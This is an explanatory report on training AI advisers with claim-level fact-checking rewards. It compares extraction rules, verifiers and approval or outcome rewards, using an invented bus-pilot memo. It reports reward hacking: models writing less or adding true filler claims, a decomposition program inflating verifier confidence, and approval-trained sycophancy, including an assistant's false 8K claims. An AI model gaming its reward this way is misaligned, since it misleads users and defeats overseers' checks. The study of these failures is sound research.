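# Claim-level fact checking as a training reward for AI advisers

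## What claim-level fact checking is and why advisers might be trained on it

Claim-level fact checking splits a long text into single factual statements and compares each one with outside evidence, such as search results or an encyclopedia. Researchers developed it to measure how often language models, the systems behind chatbots, get facts wrong. They soon used it for training too, at first by checking a batch of answers in advance and training a model to favor the more accurate ones. Since 2025, some have run the checks during training. The model writes a new answer, a second program checks its claims, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that do well on the checks.

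Claim-level fact checking could be used to train AI advisers, which give long answers meant to help someone decide. These answers contain facts, interpretation and usually a recommendation. A computer can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or run a piece of code to see whether it works, but it has no comparable test for the advice to build a bridge or take a job. Developers could instead reward answers that users like, but this favours agreeable answers. They could also wait to see how the advice turns out, but this yields few signals, most of them late and noisy. Fact checks arrive within seconds and do not depend on what the user wants to hear, though they cover only part of what an adviser does.

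### An example memo

The following example is invented, including its cities and figures. A mayor who favours the city's free-bus pilot asks an AI adviser whether to extend it for another year. The adviser replies with a memo:

> The free-bus pilot began on 1 March 2025. It cost $4 million in its first year. Ridership rose by 18% over that year, and free fares caused the rise. City A and City B both ended similar schemes. But the city can afford another year of free fares, and the benefit is worth the cost. The city should extend the pilot.

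The memo makes five factual claims, which outside evidence can show to be true or false now: the start date, the first-year cost, the 18% rise, the end of City A's scheme and the end of City B's. The claim about City B is false because its buses are still free. The memo also makes four interpretive claims, which explain, forecast, weigh or recommend, and which no single source can settle now: free fares caused the rise, the budget can cover another year, the benefit is worth the cost, and the city should extend the pilot.

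The memo doesn't mention that most of the new riders used to walk, which the city already knows from a passenger survey. A mayor who hoped free buses would take cars off the road would want to know this.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

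A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model writes four versions of the bus memo, and the reward is the share of factual claims that the evidence supports. The versions score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Training pushes the model towards the first version and away from the last, while the middle two are neither reinforced nor discouraged. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. This is one reason developers like a dense reward, a signal that arrives at once and distinguishes between many parts of an answer or many degrees of quality. With a single pass-or-fail mark for "no errors at all", a memo with one mistake would score the same as a memo with two.

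Developers usually add a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model's behaviour close to that of the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the known ideal solution to this trade-off between reward and penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

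Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. In this idealised picture, training reweights answers the model might already have given. Features that are common among high-scoring answers become more common, whether or not anyone intended to reward them.

Training on fact checks can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models trained on fact checks. A model can raise its share of true claims by writing less, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Rewarding detail as well can lead the model to add filler claims, which are true and supported but do not help answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one of the paper's early models replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work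 were not readily available, then gave a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Checking facts does not by itself make a reward safer than others, so the case for fact checks depends on how the alternatives perform.

### Rewarding approval

The standard way to train an assistant on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant's training uses those predictions as the reward. This may make the assistant sycophantic, meaning that it tends to affirm the user's view even when the facts or sound judgement contradict it.

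People seem to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments in which 2,405 participants read or discussed advice about interpersonal conflicts. Participants rated replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality than those that didn't, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Replies that took their side also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A transport budget is quite different from a quarrel with a friend, but the mayor also has a position to defend.

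To test whether reward models learn this preference, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief held by the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled more and more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as expected from the formula above.

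In the experiment closest to an adviser's work, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customers during training. The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a stated requirement.

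| Measure | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On the value scale, a purchase that fails the requirement counts as −1 and no purchase counts as 0, so people who used the approval-trained assistant would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their first ratings barely reflected this. In one example from the study, the approval-trained model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Checking that claim against the product data would have caught the error.

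Other evidence makes approval look less harmful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons and found only a modest preference for agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets. These margins were often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the datasets differed, with a margin of 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one and 2.3 points against it in another.

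Approval training is not the only source of deference, either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 open models, saved at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model, before any training as an assistant, already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed. Base models largely kept their stated answers when the user objected, while every model with later training gave them up more often. A developer who replaced approval with fact checks would therefore still start from a somewhat deferential model. But approval does carry a bias, uneven and often small, and optimisation can enlarge it, which is unhelpful to a mayor who has already made up their mind.

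### Rewarding outcomes

Results are harder to flatter. If the bus scheme fails, it fails however pleasant the memo was, and there is good evidence that models can learn from outcomes when these arrive quickly. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that collects questions each evening about events due to resolve the next day, for instance whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A model searches the web and gives a probability. The system stores the attempt, looks up the result a day later, computes the reward and updates the model, discarding questions whose results it cannot find. Three open models improved over successive rounds. *Future-as-Label* (2026) likewise reports better accuracy and calibration from rewards that wait for real events to resolve. (A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.)

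Even so, outcomes are an imperfect training signal. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was the negative of the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The standard GRPO algorithm made the model badly overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The researchers attribute this to a step in which GRPO takes the difference between each answer's score and the group average and divides it by the spread of the group's scores, which shrinks the heavy penalty for a rare confident miss. Removing that step cut the share to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes produced gibberish. Their best version, trained with a different algorithm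 and 100,000 extra synthetic questions, was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, but less accurate than the market prices.

Those thousands of questions had clear answers, but the bus memo offers much less to learn from. The city would need at least another year to see how the extension went, and ridership in that year would also depend on fuel prices, the weather and the local economy. Nobody would observe the same city without free buses, so even a good year would not prove that the advice was good. The result would also be a single verdict on the whole memo, which would not show that the sentence about City B was wrong.

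Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating hindsight. This works well for choosing a television, where the simulation only has to reveal whether the product has the required feature. They acknowledge that decisions with complex, long-term consequences will need something more elaborate.

### Rewarding facts

A fact check needs no forecast of how the pilot will turn out. It runs in four steps:

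1. **Extract.** A language model lists the factual claims in the answer, each worded so that a reader can understand it on its own. This is claim extraction.
2. **Retrieve.** A search tool looks for evidence on each claim.
3. **Judge.** A verifier, usually another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict: supported, contradicted or unsettled by the evidence found.
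4. **Score.** A formula turns the verdicts into a reward.

If the search finds the right records, the verifier will mark four of the memo's five factual claims as supported and the one about City B as contradicted. The memo's factual precision, the share of extracted claims that are supported, is then 80%. Its detail level, the number of supported claims, is four.

The verdicts, including the failed claim about City B, don't depend on whether the mayor likes free buses. The reward is also dense, since one memo yields five verdicts. Checking is now fast enough for training because Chen and colleagues cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by processing claims in parallel.

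But the score doesn't reflect the four interpretive claims or the new riders who used to walk. If the model deletes the words about City B, factual precision rises to 100%, but the mayor gets the same recommendation based on the same reasoning.

### From measurement to training

The method began as a way to grade models. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke AI-written biographies into short statements and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automated version, whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. They chose biographies because these consist largely of specific, verifiable statements that leave little to debate, which is not true of most advice.

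SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search but still treated every statement as something to verify. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) restricted extraction to verifiable claims and had the extractor ignore advice and subjective opinions. That made the method usable on mixed texts like the bus memo but left the advice unchecked. *VeriFastScore* (2025) then aimed to speed up the slow chain of steps.

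According to Chen and colleagues, earlier projects used claim-level scores only to prepare pairs of better and worse answers, then trained a model to prefer the better ones. Their own work, which first appeared in August 2025, checked the model's new answers during training. They describe it as the first such method for long answers. A month later, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dropped live search from the training loop to save money and relied on a prepared checklist of facts and a separate model that scores truthfulness. By May 2026, rewards based on checking answers against retrieved evidence were familiar enough for *Only Say What You Know* (2026) to use two of them as baselines for a new method. One is the graded reward built on VeriScore, and the other gives each answer a yes or no.

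## Splitting an advisory answer into checkable claims

A fact check covers only the claims that the extractor lists. If the extractor leaves out a false statement, the adviser is not penalized for it in training. If it splits a sentence in the wrong place, it may produce a claim that the adviser never made. The results therefore depend heavily on the extraction rule. On one set of medical answers, discussed below, the most generous rule yielded about seven times as many claims as the strictest.

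### From sentences to claims

Extractors usually split the answer into sentences and pass them to a language model one at a time, with some of the surrounding text. The model breaks up sentences that contain several claims. For example, "City A and City B both ended similar schemes" needs to become two claims with separate verdicts, because it could be true of City A and false of City B.

The model also has to restore missing context. A search for "It cost $4 million in its first year" would find nothing useful, so the claim has to name the free-bus pilot and the city, and give the dates of the first year. The memo never names the city because the mayor already knows it, so the model must look for the name in the mayor's question.

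Missing context can also lead to a wrong verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find that he opposes regulation in healthcare, and the verifier would reject the claim, even though this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

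In their view, a claim has enough context if adding more would not change the verdict. To test this, they had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the results. For each of the four extractors they tried, about a fifth of the claims failed this test, either because the two versions received different verdicts or because the evidence for the original did not support the full version.

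Adding context to a claim can also give the verifier more to check. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) shows how "He was a director" can become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which makes the verifier check the decade as well as the profession. On biographies written by 12 language models, adding context raised the share of supported claims from 33% to 46%, although the number of claims stayed the same. This shows how much the verdicts depend on wording, but not which figure is closer to the truth. The researchers suggest giving the verifier both versions and asking it to check only the short one.

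Next, the extractor has to leave out statements that evidence can't confirm or refute. The share of such statements depends on the kind of answer. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), annotators sorted the sentences of 500 long Chinese answers and classed 85% as facts, 9% as opinions and 2% as instructions. In answers from Microsoft Copilot, Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in 63% of sentences. People find this distinction hard to make. The three annotators' agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

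The last step is to remove duplicate claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. With this overlap, the reward counts a single correct sentence four times and may penalize a single mistake several times.

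### Four extraction rules

FActScore breaks every sentence into statements that each contain one piece of information. It does not separate facts from opinions. Song and colleagues point out that it also leaves pronouns as they are, so a claim may begin "His notable film credits include". These pronouns do little harm in a biography, where it is clear who they refer to.

VeriScore extracts claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time, place or identity needed to make them specific. The model works through the answer one sentence at a time, and is also given the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence. Its instructions exclude advice, opinions, stories, personal experiences and hypotheticals. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare its lists with SAFE's and pick the one with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content.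 The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. This shows that VeriScore does what its designers wanted, but is little evidence of whether that suits an adviser. *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure of quality, so advice went unchecked in the final test too.

Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, Claimify, works in three stages:

1. **Selection.** A model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. If only part of it does, the model rewrites the sentence to keep that part. Because its judgement can vary from run to run, Claimify asks three times and keeps the sentence if at least two runs agree.
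2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words or grammar that readers could take in more than one way. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence.
3. **Decomposition.** The model writes out the separate claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets, which warns the reader that these words were not in the sentence.

Like VeriScore, Claimify discards advice. For example, it dropped a recommendation that a traveller use public transport, walk or cycle instead of renting a car.

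In *MedScore*, a method designed for medical answers, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) try to keep the advice by rewriting it as a factual claim.

| Method | What counts as one claim | Missing context | Advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One piece of information | Left missing | Kept as they are |
| VeriScore | One event or state with its details | Filled in from the question and nearby sentences | Dropped |
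| Claimify | A fact that makes sense alone, with no fixed size | Filled in, or the sentence dropped if unclear | Dropped |
| MedScore | A fact with its conditions | Filled in with general descriptions, such as "people with soreness" | Restated as facts |

Metropolitansky and Larson compared several claim extractors on 396 Copilot answers. They divided each sentence into small pieces of information, labelled each piece as checkable or not, and looked at which pieces each extractor included in its claims.

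| Extractor | Checkable pieces captured | Uncheckable pieces included |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 87.4% | 73.8% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 3.1% |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 11.2% |

VeriScore excludes nearly all the opinion but also loses almost half the facts. Claimify seems to do much better, but the comparison leaves out every sentence that Claimify discarded as ambiguous, so it doesn't count any facts lost with those sentences.

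Those discarded sentences would matter more in training than in measurement. Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence even if part of it is clear and checkable, so a model could avoid a bad verdict by writing vaguely. For example, "City B has since changed course too" might never reach the verifier, but it would still leave the mayor with the same false impression.

Bullet points, which advisers use a lot, are also hard to split into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be a recommendation or a description of what some organisation has done. The list's heading would make this clear, but in a long list it may fall outside the five preceding sentences that the model is given.

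### A test on medical advice

Most tests of claim extraction use biographies or general questions. Huang and colleagues used answers to people seeking health advice, so their test is the most relevant to AI advisers.

The first dataset, AskDocsAI, contains 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. A language model rewrote each doctor's reply to be friendlier and clearer, with instructions not to add any diagnosis or treatment. The second, PUMA, contains about 10,000 answers that ordinary users wrote on Yahoo! Answers. These are shorter and rougher. For example, one answer is just the word "powder".

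The researchers first listed the ways in which extraction goes wrong on such texts.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim describes the conversation or offers sympathy | "I spoke with your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | The claim adds to the sentence or distorts it | "The tests are rare", from a sentence that says "if the tests are rare" |
| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition or an important detail | "They may recommend that you see a specialist", from the same sentence |
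| Wrongly structured | The claim is a command, or sits inside a phrase like "they said" | "Take ibuprofen for your pain" |
| Context-dependent | The claim relies on a vague reference | "Ice is good for this situation" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another with small changes | "Don't worry too much" beside a fuller version of the same advice |
| Omitted | No claim covers an important fact | An informative answer that yields no claims |

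They then ran FActScore, VeriScore and MedScore on both datasets. Two of the researchers labelled every claim from three AskDocsAI answers by hand to see how many were usable.

| Measure | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer, AskDocsAI | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims, AskDocsAI | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Claims per answer, PUMA | 13.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Answers with no claims, PUMA | 0% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
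| Claims labelled by hand | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid claims among these | 14 (18.7%) | 28 (71.8%) | 9 (90%) |

FActScore produced many claims, but most were unusable. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims were valid, but it found only nine valid claims where MedScore found 28. These percentages are very rough because they come from only three answers. If one more of VeriScore's claims had been invalid, its score would have fallen from 90% to 80%. The researchers also wrote the definition of validity and developed MedScore on AskDocsAI, so we'd expect it to do well there.

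PUMA is a fairer test, because the researchers left MedScore's instructions unchanged and annotators had already marked which passages gave causes, suggestions or information. On average, 82% of VeriScore's claims followed from those passages, against 65% for MedScore and 60% for FActScore. But VeriScore often extracted no claims from answers that contained such passages. When the researchers scored each such case as −1, VeriScore's average fell to 47% and MedScore's only to 63%. The researchers chose the size of that penalty, and a smaller one could rank VeriScore first again. FActScore stays at 60%, which seems high, because the measure checks whether a claim follows from a useful passage and ignores most of the errors listed above.

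The three methods treated one PUMA answer very differently. A user who was asked for the quickest way to lose weight suggested starving yourself, mentioned laxatives, said they did not recommend it and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. FActScore extracted nine claims, including "There is a recommendation being discussed". VeriScore extracted none. MedScore extracted three: that starving oneself is not considered healthy, that laxatives are "mentioned as a method", and that quick weight loss is not healthy. MedScore's claims are sensible, but a verifier could support all three without noticing that the answer had suggested starvation as an option.

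The extraction rule also changed the answers' measured factual precision. When a verifier compared the claims with medical literature, AskDocsAI answers scored 45% with FActScore's claims, 63% with MedScore's and 65% with VeriScore's. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the figures were 32%, 70% and 82%. These averages leave out answers with no claims. Because the answers were identical, a factual precision score means very little unless the developer also reports the extraction rule.

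Repairing a bad list of claims after extraction didn't work well. Huang and colleagues tried Core, a filter that removes unfaithful and overlapping claims, on MedScore's output. Core cut the number of claims per answer from 13.6 to 8.2, but in the hand-labelled sample it removed good and bad claims at about the same rate, leaving 19 valid claims out of 26. They also tried Wanner and colleagues' method of restoring context, but it turned "I spoke to your doctor" into "I spoke to the doctor responsible for your care", which is more specific but no easier to check.

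### Conditions and instructions

Good advice is often conditional, and Huang and colleagues say existing methods handle conditional sentences badly. Splitting "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor" into the smallest possible claims could give "The pain gets worse" and "You should call a doctor". The adviser didn't say that the pain would get worse, and advised calling a doctor only if it did. A verifier might reject both claims, and training would then discourage a sensible sentence.

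MedScore deals with this by instructing the model to keep each fact with its conditions and to turn commands into statements of the form "doing something is helpful for some conditions". The sentence about pain could become "Calling a doctor is helpful if pain gets worse", which medical literature can support or contradict. In the researchers' example, a sentence about what a doctor may recommend becomes "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful."

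The method isn't fully reliable even in the examples that the researchers corrected by hand. One starts with advice that a patient increase their activities gradually "once the soreness starts to subside", beginning with small steps. The first claim taken from this advice keeps the condition, but the next, "People with soreness should start with small steps", omits it and might lead someone to get out of bed too early.

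Restating advice also weakens it. "You should take ibuprofen" implies that ibuprofen is a better choice for this patient than paracetamol or doing nothing, while "ibuprofen is helpful for pain" only implies that it does some good. A verifier could support the restated claim even when the patient has a stomach ulcer, which would make the original advice bad. MedScore therefore makes more of an advisory answer checkable, but it checks the general fact behind a recommendation rather than whether the recommendation suits the person.

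### How much should one claim contain?

Small claims make it easy to see which part of a sentence is wrong, but they tend to lose their conditions. Larger claims keep the conditions, but one wrong detail can make the whole claim unsupported. For example, if ridership rose by 18% over two years, the claim "Ridership rose by 18% in the pilot's first year" is unsupported even though the 18% figure is correct.

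Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to get the benefits of both. They write each claim as a core fact with a subject, a relation and an object, and attach details such as time, place or cause as separate labels. The ridership claim would look like this:

(bus ridership, rose by, 18%) + (period: first year of the pilot)

The verifier receives the whole claim but marks which part is wrong. The core fact and each of its labels each count as one unit, so a claim that correctly reports a rise but gives the wrong period would earn one unit out of two. Repeated units count only once, so attaching the same period to several claims about ridership wouldn't inflate the score.

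Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had already judged each fact. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, against 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, a method that uses core facts without labels. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models they tried, but the gains were small, and biographies are an easy kind of text. Partial credit also looks riskier for advice than for biographies. If an adviser names the right drug but the wrong interval between doses, partial credit would reward an answer that could hurt someone.

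The best claim size may also depend on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and measured how confident different verifiers were about them. A Llama model with eight billion parameters was most confident with single facts when it could consult retrieved evidence. A smaller model trained specifically for fact checking did best with four facts per claim.

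The researchers then trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further, a method they call dynamic decomposition. The program's reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, which they measured as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Measuring confidence requires no human labels, and across their experiments confidence closely tracked accuracy.

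The trained program raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on claims written by the search assistant Perplexity, but on claims written by ChatGPT it raised the verifier's confidence without making its verdicts more accurate. For ChatGPT claims that contained four facts, the program led to lower accuracy than any of the four standard methods of splitting, with 65% when evidence was retrieved, compared with 81% to 89% for the standard methods. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a verifier too weak for ChatGPT's more complicated claims. It is also a clear case of reward hacking, since the program learned to produce claims that the verifier judged with high confidence, whether or not its verdicts were correct.

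Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, tie the reward more closely to correct verdicts. They used GRPO to train a model with seven billion parameters to check a claim by writing questions about it, answering them from a document and then giving a verdict. One part of the reward tests whether each question is needed. Another model tries to reach the verdict from all the answers, then tries again with one answer removed:

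- If removing the answer turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, the question scores 1.
- If the verdict is correct either way, it scores ½.
- If the verdict is wrong either way, it scores 0.
- If removing the answer turns a wrong verdict into a correct one, it scores −1.

A set of questions gets the score of its lowest-scoring question, so good questions can't offset a misleading one. For the memo's claim that both cities ended their schemes, the model might write one question about each city. The claim would look true without the answer about City B, so that question scores 1. It would still look false without the answer about City A, so that question scores ½, as does the whole set. The researchers had first tried asking a model how relevant each question was, but it rated nearly all of them about 0.9, including some that led to the wrong verdict.

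On nine benchmarks similar to its training data, the trained model reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, which is the average of its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones. The same model without this training scored 83.7% when asked directly for a verdict. It scored 81.9% with the best existing method for splitting claims into questions, so splitting without training was worse than not splitting. On two less familiar benchmarks, the trained model scored 69.8%, and leaving out the test of whether each question is needed lowered this score by 4.8 points.

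These experiments supplied the evidence and started from a single claim, so they don't show how well the method would split a long answer. They do suggest that developers should judge a way of splitting by the verdicts it leads to, because small, neat claims may look right and still produce worse checks.

### The memo under a strict and a loose rule

The bus memo has six sentences. A strict rule, in the style of VeriScore or Claimify, keeps only the claims that evidence can confirm or refute, while a loose rule, in the style of FActScore, splits the whole memo into small claims and keeps them all.

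| Sentence | Claims under the strict rule | Claims under the loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pilot | 1: the date | 2: there is a pilot; the date |
| Cost | 1: the first-year cost | 1: the first-year cost |
| Ridership and its cause | 1: the 18% rise | 3: ridership rose; it rose by 18%; free fares caused the rise |
| City A and City B | 2: each city ended its scheme | 4: each city had a scheme; each city ended it |
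| Affordability and value | 0 | 2: the city can afford another year; the benefit is worth the cost |
| Recommendation | 0 | 1: the city should extend the pilot |
| **Total** | **5** | **13** |

Suppose the verifier judges every factual claim correctly and marks the four interpretive claims as unsettled, which the formula counts as unsupported. Factual precision is still 80% under the strict rule, but it is 62% under the loose rule, where eight of 13 claims are supported. The loose rule also doubles the detail level from four to eight, although the mayor has learned nothing more. Removing the overlaps, such as "ridership rose" beside "ridership rose by 18%", leaves nine claims and lowers factual precision to 44%.

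Under the loose rule, the recommendation lowers the memo's score however good it is, so training would favour memos that don't recommend anything. Under the strict rule, the recommendation doesn't affect the score, so training wouldn't constrain what the model recommends.

The causal claim is harder to classify. VeriScore's instructions exclude opinions and hypotheticals but don't mention causes, so an extractor that follows them strictly might well include "free fares caused the rise" as a sixth claim. The reward would then depend on whether the search happened to find someone who had said the same thing.

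MedScore's approach would restate the recommendation as something like "Extending the free-bus pilot is helpful", but the memo gives no goal for the extension. If the goal is to get more people onto buses, the ridership figures offer some support for the claim. If the goal is to take cars off the road, the passenger survey is evidence against it, because most of the new riders used to walk.

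## Finding evidence and judging each claim

After extraction, the verifier needs evidence on each claim. Suppose City B's council voted to end free fares but reversed the decision a month later, so the memo's claim that City B ended its scheme is false. A search might find a news article about the vote, the transport authority's page of current fares, both or neither. The verdict depends on which of these the verifier reads.

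### Which sources count

Developers can let the verifier search the open web, or limit it to Wikipedia, official statistics or a collection of documents they have chosen. The open web has the widest coverage. In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested their verifier on AI-written answers to history questions. It found support for 45% of the claims when it used Wikipedia and 76% when it used Google results.

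Wikipedia is unlikely to give the first-year cost of a local bus pilot, but the city's budget documents would. A developer training an adviser for local government might therefore do better with a chosen collection of documents, though the verifier can't find anything outside it. SciFact comes with 5,183 research abstracts for checking its 1,409 scientific claims, 516 of which are labelled "no info". *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) leaves those claims out of its work on web search, because the label only means that none of the abstracts settles the claim, and evidence might well exist elsewhere.

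### Searching and reading

SAFE has a language model write five Google queries about each claim and judge the claim from the results. In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with existing human labels for about 16,000 claims from AI-written biographies and found that the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76.

This helped to persuade people that a program could replace paid raters, but the raters had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. SAFE may therefore have been right in some disagreements only because it had more evidence. By these figures, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any that both SAFE and the raters got wrong.

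SAFE reads only the snippets on the search results page, which often lack context. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A rival method, BAFE, makes one query and reads the top five results carefully. It judged the claim correctly and agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did.

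The wording of the query also affects which sources the verifier finds. Searching for "City B ends free bus scheme" will probably turn up the article about the vote, while searching for "City B bus fares" is more likely to turn up the fares page. A verifier that searches only for the claim as written may therefore find mostly sources that agree with it.

FactReasoner uses the claim itself as the query and reads up to 4,000 characters from each of the top three Wikipedia results or top five Google results. It can then compare each claim with the passages found for every other claim in the answer. For example, a page found while checking a pilot program's start date might also give its cost. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, this comparison cut the average error in factual precision, measured against human labels, from 23 percentage points to 11. With the same model and passages, FActScore's instructions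 gave an error of 16 points and VeriScore's gave 27.

### Contradicted or unsettled

Early verifiers such as FActScore only decided whether the evidence supported a claim, so they grouped false claims with true ones that nobody had written about online. Later methods usually separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those it leaves unsettled.

Verifiers don't apply this distinction consistently. Marinescu and colleagues gave three models VeriScore's instructions and the same biographies and Wikipedia passages. The biographies had about 31 claims each, and people had judged about 20 of those to be supported.

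| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 (8 billion parameters) | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 13 | 1 | 15 |

Granite and Llama roughly agreed on how many claims had support, but Granite found about eight contradicted claims per biography and Llama found almost none. The human labels can't show which model was right, because they don't separate false claims from unsupported ones. If a developer penalized contradicted claims more heavily than unsupported ones, the same biography could get very different rewards depending on which model judged it.

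Treating the two verdicts alike would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose the verifier judges the bus memo correctly, so that factual precision starts at 80%. The model could then replace the false claim about City B with an invention that no source covers, such as "City B's officials privately regret their scheme". Or it could add the finding that most new riders used to walk, which is true but, let's say, comes from an unpublished city survey. The table gives the memo's factual precision under three ways of scoring unsettled claims.

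| Version of the memo | Unsettled counts as wrong | Unsettled earns half | Unsettled left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Invention replaces the City B claim | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Survey finding added | 67% | 75% | 80% |

Leaving unsettled claims out of the score gives the adviser a perfect score despite the invented claim. Counting them as wrong removes the incentive to invent claims, but it lowers the memo's score by 13 points for including the fact the mayor most needs. It would also push the adviser towards facts that are widely repeated online. Giving half credit reduces both problems but solves neither. Giving the verifier access to the survey would help more than any of these rules, at least for this claim.

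### Training a verifier

Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train the verifier itself. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with three billion parameters to search a fixed collection up to three times, then return one of three verdicts and cite the evidence for it. The algorithm was GRPO, and the reward had three parts:

- up to 2 points for the right verdict
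- up to 1 point for citing the right evidence and nothing else
- 1 point for following the required format.

On supported and contradicted claims, the model got the full 2 points only if it cited all the evidence that annotators had listed. It got 1 point for citing more than half and none for citing less. The researchers used this rule to discourage shortcuts, such as marking a claim as supported after checking only one part of it. When they removed it, one model's coverage of the evidence dropped sharply after about 60 training steps.

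After training, the better of the two models, a version of Qwen2.5, gave the correct verdict 61% of the time on both training datasets, up from 50% on one and 43% on the other. It improved by one to nine percentage points on three datasets it had not trained on. All of these tests were easier than real fact checking, because the researchers kept only the claims, about 70% of the total, that GPT-4o had judged perfectly when given the evidence.

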